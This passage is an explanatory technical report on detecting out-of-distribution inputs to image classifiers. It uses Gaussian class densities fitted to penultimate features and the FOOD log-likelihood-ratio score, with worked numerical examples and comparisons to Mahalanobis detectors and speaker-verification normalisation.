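# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with a likelihood ratio between class Gaussians in a classifier's penultimate features

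## What is an out-of-distribution score, and why build one from a classifier's features?

Out-of-distribution detection is the problem of detecting when a machine-learning model receives an input unlike its training data. The problem is most serious for neural classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes and have no output for "none of these". Inputs like the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from another source, usually ones that belong to none of the trained classes, are called out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector computes one number per input, the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold to accept or reject the classifier's answer.

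*FOOD* (Amit, Levy and colleagues, 2020) proposed the score this report covers. The method gives each class a Gaussian density over the network's internal features, then compares the log-likelihood of the predicted class with that of the other classes.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a practical need for out-of-distribution detection in networks that identify bacteria from genetic sequences, for instance to diagnose sepsis. It cites estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria nobody has yet catalogued. A classifier trained on the known species will assign many of these sequences to a known species, often with high confidence.

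### A house number in a ten-class classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, all animals or vehicles. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. No CIFAR-10 class fits a house number, so a good detector for a network trained on CIFAR-10 should reject nearly all SVHN images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They used a ResNet, a common image network, and took its confidence in its top class as the score. At a threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the detector rejected only 32.19% of the house numbers.

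The fault lies largely in the last layer. Everything before it turns the image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, often several hundred numbers long: the penultimate features. The last layer then computes one number per class, the logit $z_c = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$, from a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

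The division in softmax makes the outputs for the known classes sum to one, whether or not any of those classes fits the input. With three classes whose logits are 5, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 97.6%. Subtracting ten from each logit means every class fits far worse, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. Those differences also tend to grow as features move away from the origin. With zero biases, doubling the feature vector doubles the logits to 10, 2 and 0, which raises the top probability to 99.96%. An input can therefore be far from all the training data and still get a probability near one, provided it is on one class's side of the decision boundary.

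Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its average confidence in the predicted digit was 91%.

### The first score, and how to grade one

The same paper nevertheless made that confidence, the largest of the softmax outputs, the field's first standard score, known as the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that it can be useful for ranking inputs even when it is useless as a probability. Noise got 91% on average, but real digits usually got more. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its score as a baseline that was still not easy to beat five years later.

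In this report, a high score means ID. The detector accepts an input when its score $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. OOD inputs are usually unavailable in advance, so $\lambda$ is commonly set from ID data alone, at the value that accepts 95% of ID inputs. TNR95 is the share of OOD inputs rejected at that threshold, and FPR95 is the share accepted, so the two sum to 100%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

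A small invented example shows how these measures can differ. Suppose twenty ID photographs score 1 and then every whole number from 4 to 22, while four house numbers score 0, 2, 3 and 9.5. A threshold of 4 keeps nineteen of the twenty photographs, which is 95%. It rejects three of the four house numbers, so TNR95 is 75% and FPR95 is 25%. AUROC is the share of photograph and house-number pairs in which the photograph scores higher. The four house numbers score below 20, 19, 19 and 13 photographs respectively, so AUROC is 71 of 80 pairs, or 88.75%.

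Suppose instead that all four house numbers score 4.5. Each scores below eighteen photographs, so AUROC rises slightly, to 90%. But all four score above the threshold, so TNR95 drops from 75% to zero. Lee and colleagues' softmax result shows a somewhat similar gap, with an AUROC of 89.89% but a TNR95 of only 32.19%.

Papers differ on which group they call "positive". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts OOD inputs as the positives. Switching the positive class leaves AUROC unchanged if the sign of the score is also flipped, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, but it changes the false positive rate. With OOD as the positive class, that rate is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the first version of the example, catching all four house numbers means rejecting seven of the twenty photographs, so the rate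 would be 35% instead of 25%.

No realistic threshold separates all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compare handwritten digits with pictures of clothing and show that some familiar digits always get high uncertainty and some clothes always get low uncertainty.

### Near and far

A detector's grade depends heavily on what it has to reject. Researchers normally take one whole dataset as ID and test against others that share none of its classes. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data closely and far-OOD inputs do not. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, put it in terms of what changes: near-OOD data differ from the ID data only in their classes, whereas far-OOD data also differ plainly in style or domain. Zhang and colleagues use these groupings:

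| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 contains small object photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in a hundred other classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Places365 contains scenes, and ImageNet-1K has over a million larger photographs in a thousand classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, an image of a house number is a far-OOD input, which is supposed to be easy to detect.

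ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not label its OOD sets near or far by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors did. A "near" set for ImageNet is therefore one on which those detectors did poorly. They also dropped resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, which earlier papers had used, because the resizing left visible artifacts that made detection trivial. High scores from before about 2020 may be partly due to such artifacts.

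### Measuring distance in feature space

The softmax output omits information that the features still hold. With ten classes and several hundred features, most directions in feature space are perpendicular to all ten weight vectors, so an input can move far from the training data along them without changing any logit. Amit and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which inputs of the same class cluster together, more tightly in deeper layers, until the classes separate completely in the penultimate layer. This suggests measuring how far an input lies from the nearest cluster.

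The multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve in $d$ dimensions, is the standard way to describe a cluster. It has a mean $\mu$, which marks the centre, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each feature and the correlations between them. Its log-density at a feature vector $f$ is

$$\log \mathcal{N}(f;\mu,\Sigma) = -\tfrac12\left[(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu) + \log|\Sigma| + d\log 2\pi\right]$$

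The term with $2\pi$ depends only on the number of features, so it never affects a comparison. The term with the determinant $|\Sigma|$ measures how much space the cluster takes up. A broad Gaussian spreads the same total probability over more space, so its density at the centre is lower. The first term in the bracket is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the mean in units of the features' spread.

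Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and an input lies 3 away from the mean in both. The narrow feature contributes $(3/1)^2 = 9$ and the broad one $(3/3)^2 = 1$, for a squared distance of 10, whereas Euclidean distance would count both deviations equally. The log-density is $-\tfrac12(10 + 2.20 + 3.68) = -7.94$. When features correlate, $\Sigma^{-1}$ also gives more weight to deviations that go against the correlation.

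Class densities are attractive for detection because, unlike softmax outputs, they do not have to sum to one across the classes. An image of a house number can therefore have a low density under all ten classes at once.

Lee and colleagues turned the idea into a detector that works on a finished network, with no retraining. They pass the training set through the network and average the features of each class to get its mean $\hat\mu_c$. Then they pool the deviations from those means into a single tied covariance, one matrix for all classes:

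$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \left(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\right)\left(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\right)^\top$$

Here $N$ is the number of training inputs and $y_i$ is the class of input $i$. The score of a new input is minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Since every class shares $\hat\Sigma$, the other two terms of the log-density are constants, so the score ranks inputs in the same order as their highest class density.

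Lee and colleagues motivate treating the features as Gaussian by showing that Gaussian classes with a tied covariance lead to a softmax classifier. They apply Bayes' rule to get the probability of each class. Expanding the squared distance gives a term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ that is identical for every class and cancels, leaving exactly a softmax layer with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. A softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian features, however, and they say only that the features "might" have this form. As supporting evidence, they found that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the original softmax.

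On the house numbers, switching to the plain version of the score, with no other change, raised TNR95 from 32.19% to 54.51% and AUROC from 89.89% to 93.92%. The headline TNR95 of 97.37% also required a small perturbation of each input to raise its score and a weighted sum of scores from several layers. Lee and colleagues tuned these additions on 1,000 images from each of the ID and OOD datasets, but a deployed system would not have those OOD images. When they tuned on adversarial images instead (ID images altered to fool the classifier), TNR95 was 87.8%.

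The plain single-layer Mahalanobis score did less well on broader tests. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Zhang and colleagues measured a near-OOD AUROC of 58.69% for it, against 80.27% for maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet-1K the figures were 55.44% and 76.02%. Softmax was slightly ahead even on far-OOD inputs to a CIFAR-10 network, the setting closest to Lee and colleagues' own. Researchers have kept trying to improve the distance score. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, scores inputs by how their distances to the classes vary. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one ImageNet network and found no method that was best throughout.

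### The likelihood ratio and its missing half

A density score measures how common an input is among ID data. Statistical theory supports measuring instead how much more common the input is among ID data than among OOD data. If the two densities, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, are known, a likelihood-ratio test accepts the input when $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$ is large enough. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) states that, among all tests that wrongly reject a given share of ID inputs, this one wrongly accepts the fewest OOD inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ratio is therefore the best possible score on benchmarks that measure AUROC or error rates at a fixed threshold.

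Density alone can fail badly by this standard. *FLatS* (2023) gives a one-dimensional example in which ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow one with the same mean and standard deviation 0.1. The ID density is higher at 0 than at 1, so a density score ranks 0 as more ID-like. This ranking is wrong, because the OOD density is ten times the ID density at 0 but smaller than the ID density by a factor of more than $10^{20}$ at 1.

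Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use the same construction to explain why generative models, which learn the density of whole images, can assign a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs they trained on. The house-number images seem to lie within the CIFAR-10 distribution, with a similar mean and less variance. Ren and colleagues found the same weakness in genetic sequences, where likelihood alone reached an AUROC of only 62.6% because it mostly tracked a sequence's chemical composition.

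Nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, which would have to cover everything the classifier was not trained on. The lemma does not apply to such a loosely defined alternative. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) notes that the lemma compares two fully specified distributions, and that when the alternative is a family of distributions, there is in general no single best test. Every ratio score therefore needs a stand-in for $p_{\text{out}}$, and most of the differences between such scores come from the choice of stand-in.

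The simplest stand-in for the out-of-distribution density is a constant. The ratio then reduces to the in-distribution density, and *FLatS* points out that most distance-based detectors implicitly make this assumption. Ren and colleagues instead train a second generative model on randomly corrupted inputs so that it learns mainly the background statistics. Dividing by its likelihood cancels the background. Other methods, including *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), use a collected set of real outliers, which works to the extent that these resemble the outliers encountered later.

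Amit and colleagues replace the unknown out-of-distribution density with the Gaussians of the classes the classifier did not predict. The classifier already has these Gaussians, so the method requires no outliers and no second model. However, the Neyman–Pearson lemma's guarantee no longer holds, because an out-of-distribution input, such as an image of a house number, is not drawn from the density of another class, such as trucks.

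## How is the last layer replaced by one Gaussian per class?

For each class, a Gaussian layer outputs the log-density of the penultimate features under that class's Gaussian. The predicted class is the one with the largest output, as with logits in an ordinary network. A softmax layer already computes part of a Gaussian model, so replacing it is a smaller change than it looks.

### Gaussian classes and softmax

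Gaussian classes with means $\mu_c$ and a tied covariance $\Sigma$ lead to a softmax layer, the link that Lee and colleagues used to motivate their distance score. The term $-\tfrac12 f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ cancels in Bayes' rule, and if a share $\pi_c$ of all inputs belongs to class $c$, the logits that remain are linear in the features:

$$z_c = \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c$$

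The first term contains the layer's weights, and the other two make up its bias.

An example with one feature and two equally common classes shows what the cancellation removes. Let the class means be 0 and 4 and both variances 1. The logits are then 0 and $4f-8$, which are equal at $f=2$, halfway between the means. An input at $f=-20$ gets logits of 0 and −88, so softmax gives the class with mean 0 a probability of almost 1. The Gaussian log-densities of the same input are −200.9 and −288.9. They also differ by 88, so the prediction and its confidence are unchanged. But a feature exactly at its class mean has a log-density of −0.9, so a value as low as −200.9 clearly shows that the input fits neither class.

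The Gaussians can't be recovered from the softmax weights, which determine only the products $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. For any invertible covariance $\Sigma$, there are means $\mu_c$ that give the same weights. The Gaussians therefore have to come from the features, either by estimation or by training.

If each class has its own covariance $\Sigma_c$, the quadratic term $f^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}f$ in the log-density differs between classes and no longer cancels, so the boundaries between classes are curved. Statisticians call this classifier quadratic discriminant analysis, and the tied version linear discriminant analysis.

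As a side effect, curved boundaries can assign an input to a class whose mean is farther away. In the example above, if the standard deviation of the class at 4 rises from 1 to 3, that class is predicted everywhere to the right of 1.67 and also everywhere to the left of −2.67, where inputs are much closer to the other mean. The input at −20 has a log-density of −34.0 under the broad class and −200.9 under the narrow one, so its predicted class changes.

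### The Gaussian layer and its loss

The Gaussian layer began as a way to improve classification. Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, replaced the last layer with class Gaussians whose means and variances the network learns along with its other weights. For a training input with features $f$ and class $y$, the basic loss is

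$$\ell = -\log P(y \mid f) \;-\; \lambda \log \mathcal{N}(f;\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, computed from the Bayes probabilities with equal class shares. It is low whenever the right class has a much higher density than the others, even if that density is itself low. If the input at −20 were a training example of the class at 0, its cross-entropy would be almost exactly zero, because the wrong class's log-density is 88 lower. If the network were trained on cross-entropy alone, its features could therefore lie anywhere on the correct side of the boundary, and the fitted densities would describe them badly.

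The second term, the likelihood term, penalises a low density under the input's own class. For the input at −20 it equals 200.9 before weighting. Wan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. This small weight is enough because the gradients move the class mean and the features towards each other with a strength proportional to $(1-P(y\mid f))+\lambda$. When the network gives the right class a probability of 0.5, that factor is 0.6, of which cross-entropy contributes 0.5. At a probability of 0.999 the factor is 0.101, of which the likelihood term contributes 0.1. So the network mostly learns to separate the classes first and to tighten them afterwards.

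Wan and colleagues also added a margin by multiplying the squared distance to the correct class's mean by $1+\alpha$ during training. An input then had to be clearly closer to that mean than to any other for the loss to be low. With the margin, the error rate of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.43% with softmax to 4.96%, and the error rate on ImageNet fell from 23.5% to 22.7%. They also suggested leaving an input unclassified if its likelihood is too low, and tested the idea on adversarial images.

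Later papers changed the likelihood term or the covariances. *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020) computes the likelihood term under the whole mixture of classes, so a feature near any class mean gets a high likelihood, and only the cross-entropy term pushes it toward the mean of its own class. *Preventing Clean Label Poisoning using Gaussian Mixture Loss* (2020) fixes every covariance to the identity matrix, so the means are the only Gaussian parameters left to learn and Mahalanobis distance becomes Euclidean distance.

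### Gaussian Isolation Machines

Before developing FOOD, Amit, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tried to get Gaussian classes without a Gaussian layer. In *GIM*, short for Gaussian Isolation Machine, they removed the last layer and trained the remaining network to output a vector of, for example, 24, 32 or 64 numbers, with the aim that each class's vectors would form a dense, isolated cluster.

The loss has a compactness term and a separation term. The compactness term has two versions. The first is the average squared distance of a class's outputs from their mean. This equals the sum of the class's variances over the output dimensions, so minimising it shrinks the cluster. The second is the variance of those squared distances, which is low when the class's outputs are all about equally far from their mean.

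The separation part adds, for each pair of classes, the quantity

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\mu_{c}-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}{2\alpha\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a large constant, unrelated to the margin above. Without it the incentive to separate would vanish too early. For a variance of 1 and means 10 apart, the expression is about $2\times10^{-22}$ when $\alpha=1$, and the network gains nothing by pushing the classes further apart. With $\alpha=100$ it is 0.61, which still leaves a useful gradient.

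Amit, Rosenberg and colleagues used Gaussians with no trainable parameters, computing each class's mean and diagonal covariance from the outputs. For prediction, they weighted each class's likelihood by its share of the training data. The OOD score was the log-likelihood alone, with no ratio. Accuracy barely fell. A VGG image network scored about 93.5% on CIFAR-10 with either last layer, a difference of at most a tenth of a point. However, training converged more slowly than with softmax, and the network had to be trained specifically for this method.

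### The covariance penalty and positive variances

GLOD, the first version of FOOD, used the layer from Wan and colleagues, with means and variances as trainable parameters. Its loss combined cross-entropy, the likelihood term and a penalty on the covariances. The final version of FOOD drops the penalty.

It helps to constrain the covariances because a network can otherwise raise the likelihood term without improving the model, just by shrinking its features. Suppose it divides all its features by ten, and the class means and standard deviations shrink with them. The Mahalanobis distances and the predictions stay the same, but each Gaussian is ten times narrower along each feature, so its density is higher and the log-likelihood rises by $\log 10 = 2.30$ per feature. With 512 features, the log-likelihood of every input rises by 1,179, and the network can keep shrinking its features without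 limit. A penalty on the covariances can discourage this. Fixing them to the identity also solves the problem, since shrinking the features then moves the classes closer together. FOOD does neither, but it trains only briefly.

Gradient descent can also make a variance negative, which leaves the density undefined. For example, if the variance is 0.02, the gradient is 3 and the step size is 0.01, the updated variance is −0.01. The common solution is to train the logarithm of the variance, because its exponential is always positive. Amit and colleagues instead used projected gradient descent, which updates the variance directly and then moves it back into the allowed range if it has left it.

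They preferred projection because it adds nothing to the network's computation, but the choice also affects learning. The gradient with respect to a log-variance is the ordinary gradient times the variance, so small variances change slowly under the logarithmic update. In the example above, it would move the variance only from 0.02 to 0.01999. This may partly explain why projection did better in GLOD's tests. Projection raised TNR95 from 66.9% to 91.1% for a CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers, but barely raised it for a CIFAR-100 network shown Tiny ImageNet.

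### Fitting the layer to a trained network

Wan and colleagues trained their networks from random weights. FOOD starts from a finished classifier and converts it:

1. Run the training set through the network and collect the penultimate features of every image.
2. For each class, average the features to get the mean $\mu_c$, and compute the variance of each feature around that mean to get the diagonal covariance.
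3. Remove the last layer and install a Gaussian layer with these means and variances as its starting parameters.
4. Fine-tune the model for up to 15 epochs (passes through the training data) on cross-entropy plus the likelihood term, and stop when the loss on held-out validation data begins to rise.

The whole procedure uses only ID data, including the validation set that determines $\lambda$.

GLOD networks trained from scratch were on average 3% less accurate than ordinary ones, compared with 1% for networks converted from trained ones. This is hard to reconcile with the gains Wan and colleagues reported from training from scratch. FOOD's loss has no margin, which might explain some of the difference, but Wan and colleagues' layer beat softmax on handwritten digits even without a margin, with an error rate of 0.49% against 0.68%.

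Fine-tuning changes both the Gaussians and the features they describe. After the first update, a class's mean parameter no longer has to equal the average of its features, because cross-entropy also pushes it away from inputs of other classes. Amit and colleagues computed the variance of every feature within a class, measured how much those variances differed from one another, and averaged over classes. The result was 600 times larger for GLOD than for ordinary ResNet-34 networks. They took this as evidence of a more complex representation, in which the clusters have different widths along different axes. But the measure grows with the fourth power of the features' overall scale, so multiplying all features by about five would produce the same increase without changing the shape of any cluster.

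A later version of the method, from a team that included four of FOOD's five authors, omits the fine-tuning. In *Fair and accurate age prediction using distribution aware data curation and augmentation*, Cao, Berend and colleagues (2020) wanted to filter out artificially altered face photographs that were too unlike an age-prediction network's training data. They copied the trained network, replaced the copy's last layer with a Gaussian layer, and computed that layer's means and covariances directly from the training features. They wanted a score that developers could add to any existing workflow.

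This version leaves the classifier unchanged, so its accuracy stays the same, and fitting takes one pass through the training data. But the Gaussians don't influence the features. FOOD's likelihood term draws each class towards its Gaussian, whereas the training-free version uses whatever clusters the original softmax training produced. Lee and colleagues' detector has the same limitation, as does the one in pytorch-ood, a software library for OOD detection. The pytorch-ood detector, documented in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm*, fits a separate covariance for every class and scores inputs by their likelihood under the whole mixture.

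### Diagonal, tied or full covariance

These methods differ in how much of each cluster's shape they estimate. Suppose a class has four training images whose two features are (2, 1), (4, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 3). The mean is (4, 2), the variances are 2 and 1, and the covariance between the features is 1. A diagonal matrix ignores the covariance, so it gives the inputs (6, 3) and (6, 1) the same squared distance from the mean, $4/2 + 1/1 = 3$. The full matrix gives 2 for (6, 3), where both features are high together as in the training data, and 10 for (6, 1), where the first is high and the second is low.

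The extra precision takes many more parameters. A full covariance of 512 features has $512\times513/2 = 131{,}328$ distinct entries. For 100 classes the options compare as follows:

| Covariance | Numbers to estimate | Fewest training inputs for an invertible matrix |
|---|---:|---|
| Diagonal, one per class | 51,200 | 2 per class |
| Full, tied | 131,328 | 612 in total |
| Full, one per class | 13,132,800 | 513 per class |

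The class means add 51,200 numbers in each case. An ordinary softmax layer of this size has 51,300 parameters in all.

The last column follows from the number of directions in which the features can vary. Once the class mean has been subtracted, $n$ inputs can vary in at most $n-1$ directions, so covering 512 directions requires at least 513 inputs, and a reliable estimate takes far more. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. A full covariance matrix for a single class therefore has zero variance in at least 13 directions, so its inverse does not exist and the logarithm of its determinant is minus infinity. Pooling the classes provides enough inputs, with 50,000 images for a single matrix.

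More data does not always make a covariance matrix invertible, because a trained network's features may not vary in every direction. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, examined a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class. In the outermost layer they examined, 29 directions held 99.5% of the variance, and the 512 features varied in only 85 independent directions, so even a tied covariance has no inverse.

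Directions with a tiny variance can also inflate the squared distance. If the estimated variance is one millionth, a deviation of 0.01 adds 100 to the squared distance, even if it is only noise. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) compared separate class covariances with one pooled covariance on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. The median effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance, was about 3.3 for the separate matrices and 115.5 for the pooled one. The pooled version also scaled every feature vector to the same length, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

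There are two common ways to repair a full matrix. Ndiour and colleagues use principal component analysis to discard the directions in which the features hardly vary, then fit the Gaussians in the smaller space. *MM++* (2026) keeps every direction and applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to its tied covariance, blending the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity. This raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest. For instance, a 10% blend changes variances of 9 and 0 to 8.55 and 0.45, which makes the matrix invertible.

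A diagonal covariance avoids most of these problems. Computing the likelihood only requires dividing by one variance at a time, and the determinant is the product of the variances. This fails only when a feature is constant within a class, for example when it is zero for every training image of that class, and setting a small minimum variance prevents this. A diagonal covariance is also faster, since comparing an input with 100 classes takes about 51,200 squared deviations rather than the roughly 26 million multiplications needed with a separate full matrix for each class. Amit and colleagues chose diagonal matrices for FOOD because of this stability and speed. In the earlier GIM experiments, they had tried full class-specific matrices, which classified better but took much longer to run.

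A tied covariance keeps the correlations between features but assumes that all classes have the same shape. Ndiour and colleagues tested that assumption on a small network trained on four handwritten digits, with only three penultimate features so that they could plot them. The clusters had different shapes, and one digit's features spread mainly along a single axis. They therefore reduced the dimensions and gave each class its own covariance. For a CIFAR-100 network shown house numbers, this raised the AUROC at the outermost layer from 73.6% with a tied covariance to 81.1%, but for a CIFAR-10 network it made almost no difference (95.2% and 95.0%). The gain on CIFAR-100 may come as much from discarding directions as from fitting separate shapes. Most distance-based detectors have kept the tied matrix. *MahaVar* still uses one in 2026, and describes a refinement, Mahalanobis++, that scales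 all feature vectors to the same length before fitting so that they better match the shared Gaussian shape.

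## What exactly does the ratio compare?

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) combines the outputs of the Gaussian layer into a single score. Let $\ell_c=\log\mathcal{N}(f(x);\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$ be the output for class $c$, $C$ the number of classes, and $\hat c$ the predicted class, which has the largest $\ell_c$. Amit and colleagues define the score as the difference between two terms:

$$p_{\text{pred}}=\ell_{\hat c},\qquad p_{\text{other}}=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}\ell_c,\qquad \mathrm{LLR}=p_{\text{pred}}-p_{\text{other}}$$

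Suppose a network with four classes gives an input the log-densities −12, −60, −75 and −90. The last three average −75, so the LLR is −12 − (−75) = 63. The LLR cannot be negative, because no class has a higher log-density than the predicted one. It is zero only when all classes fit the input equally, whether that fit is good or bad.

Amit and colleagues had used the first term alone in GIM. Subtracting the second removes whatever the log-densities have in common. This helps when the common part comes only from the scale of the features, because a network then can't raise the LLR just by shrinking them. But it can also remove useful information. If all four log-densities in the example fall by 1,000, the input is far less likely under every class, but the LLR is still 63.

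Amit and colleagues interpret the two terms as the log-likelihood that an input belongs to the predicted class's distribution and the log-likelihood that it lies outside that distribution. This interpretation is exact for the first term but loose for the second, which averages over only the other known classes and is not even the log-density of a mixture of them.

### An average of logarithms

The density of a mixture is the average of the class densities, and its log-density is the logarithm of that average. The LLR does these steps in the opposite order, which gives the logarithm of a geometric mean. Writing $p_c=e^{\ell_c}$ for the density under class $c$,

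$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}\log p_c=\log\Big(\prod_{c\neq\hat c}p_c\Big)^{1/(C-1)}\;\le\;\log\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}p_c\Big)$$

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways of combining several densities into one. It calls the arithmetic mean linear pooling and the geometric mean log-linear pooling. The arithmetic mean is the density of features drawn from one of the other classes, picked at random. The geometric mean generally does not integrate to one, so log-linear pooling includes a normalising factor, which the LLR leaves out.

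The two means can differ greatly. In the example, the mixture of the other three classes has a log-density of −61.1, close to that of the best-fitting of the three, and the log-ratio against it would be 49.1 instead of 63. If the last class's log-density drops from −90 to −900, perhaps because one of its variances is tiny, the mixture hardly changes, but the average of the logarithms falls to −345 and the LLR rises to 333. The score can rise steeply because of a class that the input was already very unlikely to belong to.

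A mixture would avoid this, but it would also bring back softmax confidence. Let $P$ be the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to the predicted class when all classes are equally common. Then

$$\log\frac{p_{\hat c}}{\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}p_c}=\log\frac{P}{1-P}+\log(C-1)$$

The right-hand side increases with $P$ and depends on nothing else about the input, so a ratio against the mixture would rank inputs exactly as the Gaussian model's maximum softmax probability does. The LLR is a different score because it averages the logarithms.

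Koliander and colleagues describe Hölder pooling, which gives a continuum between the arithmetic and geometric means of the class densities. It raises each density to a power $\alpha$, averages the results and raises the average to the power $1/\alpha$. The arithmetic mean corresponds to $\alpha=1$ and the geometric mean to the limit as $\alpha$ goes to zero. If an unnormalised Hölder mean replaces the mixture, the ratio ranks inputs like a softmax whose logits are divided by a temperature of $1/\alpha$. The LLR is the limit as this temperature goes to infinity.

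The LLR can rank inputs whose softmax confidence rounds to exactly 1. At a temperature of one, the example input's top probability is about $10^{-21}$ below 1, so ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to 1. Many other inputs get the same softmax score.

### A precedent in speaker verification

The problem of modelling "anything else" is older than OOD detection. A speaker verification system decides whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. *A Tutorial on Text-Independent Speaker Verification* (Bimbot, Bonastre and colleagues, 2004) describes the standard test as a likelihood ratio between a model of the claimed speaker and a model of the alternative, which may have to represent every other possible speaker.

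They describe two main approaches to modelling the alternative. One combines the likelihoods from models of a set of other speakers, for example by taking their average or maximum. The best results with this approach generally required a different set of background speakers for each claimed speaker. The other approach pools speech from many people and trains a single background model on it. The relative Mahalanobis distance, a later OOD score, similarly uses one Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

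T-norm, a technique described in *A Generative Model for Score Normalization in Speaker Recognition* (2017), is even closer to the LLR. It scores the recording against a cohort of other speakers, subtracts the mean of those scores from the claimed speaker's score and divides by their standard deviation. If the scores are log-likelihoods, the subtraction is the same as in the LLR, but the LLR has no division. In the four-class example, dividing reduces the score from 63 to 5.1. When the last class's log-density drops to −900, the normalised score falls to 0.85 instead of rising.

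The analogy with speaker verification is limited in two ways. An impostor is another speaker, so the cohort is a reasonable sample of the alternative, but a house number is not another kind of animal or vehicle, so the other classes don't represent it well. A verification system is also given the claimed identity, while an OOD detector picks the best-fitting class itself. Even an input that fits no class well therefore gets the most favourable comparison available.

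Cao and colleagues, who filtered altered face photographs for age prediction, changed which classes enter the average. Their version uses only the set $K$ of the $k$ most likely other classes:

$$\mathrm{LLR}_k=\ell_{\hat c}-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c\in K}\ell_c$$

Setting $k=C-1$ gives the original score, and setting $k=1$ gives the gap between the best class and the runner-up. In the four-class example, the score is 48 for $k=1$ and 55.5 for $k=2$, and neither changes when the worst class's log-density drops to −900. The restriction seems sensible for age prediction, where there are many classes and the likelihood that a child's photograph shows an 80-year-old matters little.

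Speaker verification has a similar refinement. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026) starts from AS-Norm, which normalises each score by the mean and standard deviation over the $N$ closest members of the cohort. AS-Norm treats all the selected members as equally reliable, so the paper adds their uncertainty to the calculation. The LLR has the same limitation, because it gives a class fitted to a handful of images the same weight as one fitted to thousands.

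### One Gaussian among the other classes

The average of the log-densities of the other $C-1$ class Gaussians has the same shape as the log-density of a single Gaussian, because each log-density is quadratic in the features and an average of quadratic functions is also quadratic. Koliander and colleagues mention covariance intersection, an established technique for combining Gaussian densities, as a case of the same log-linear pooling.

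To find this Gaussian, let $P$ now stand for the mean of the other classes' inverse covariances, and let $m$ be the mean of their centres weighted by those inverses:

$$P=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}\Sigma_c^{-1},\qquad m=P^{-1}\,\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}\Sigma_c^{-1}\mu_c$$

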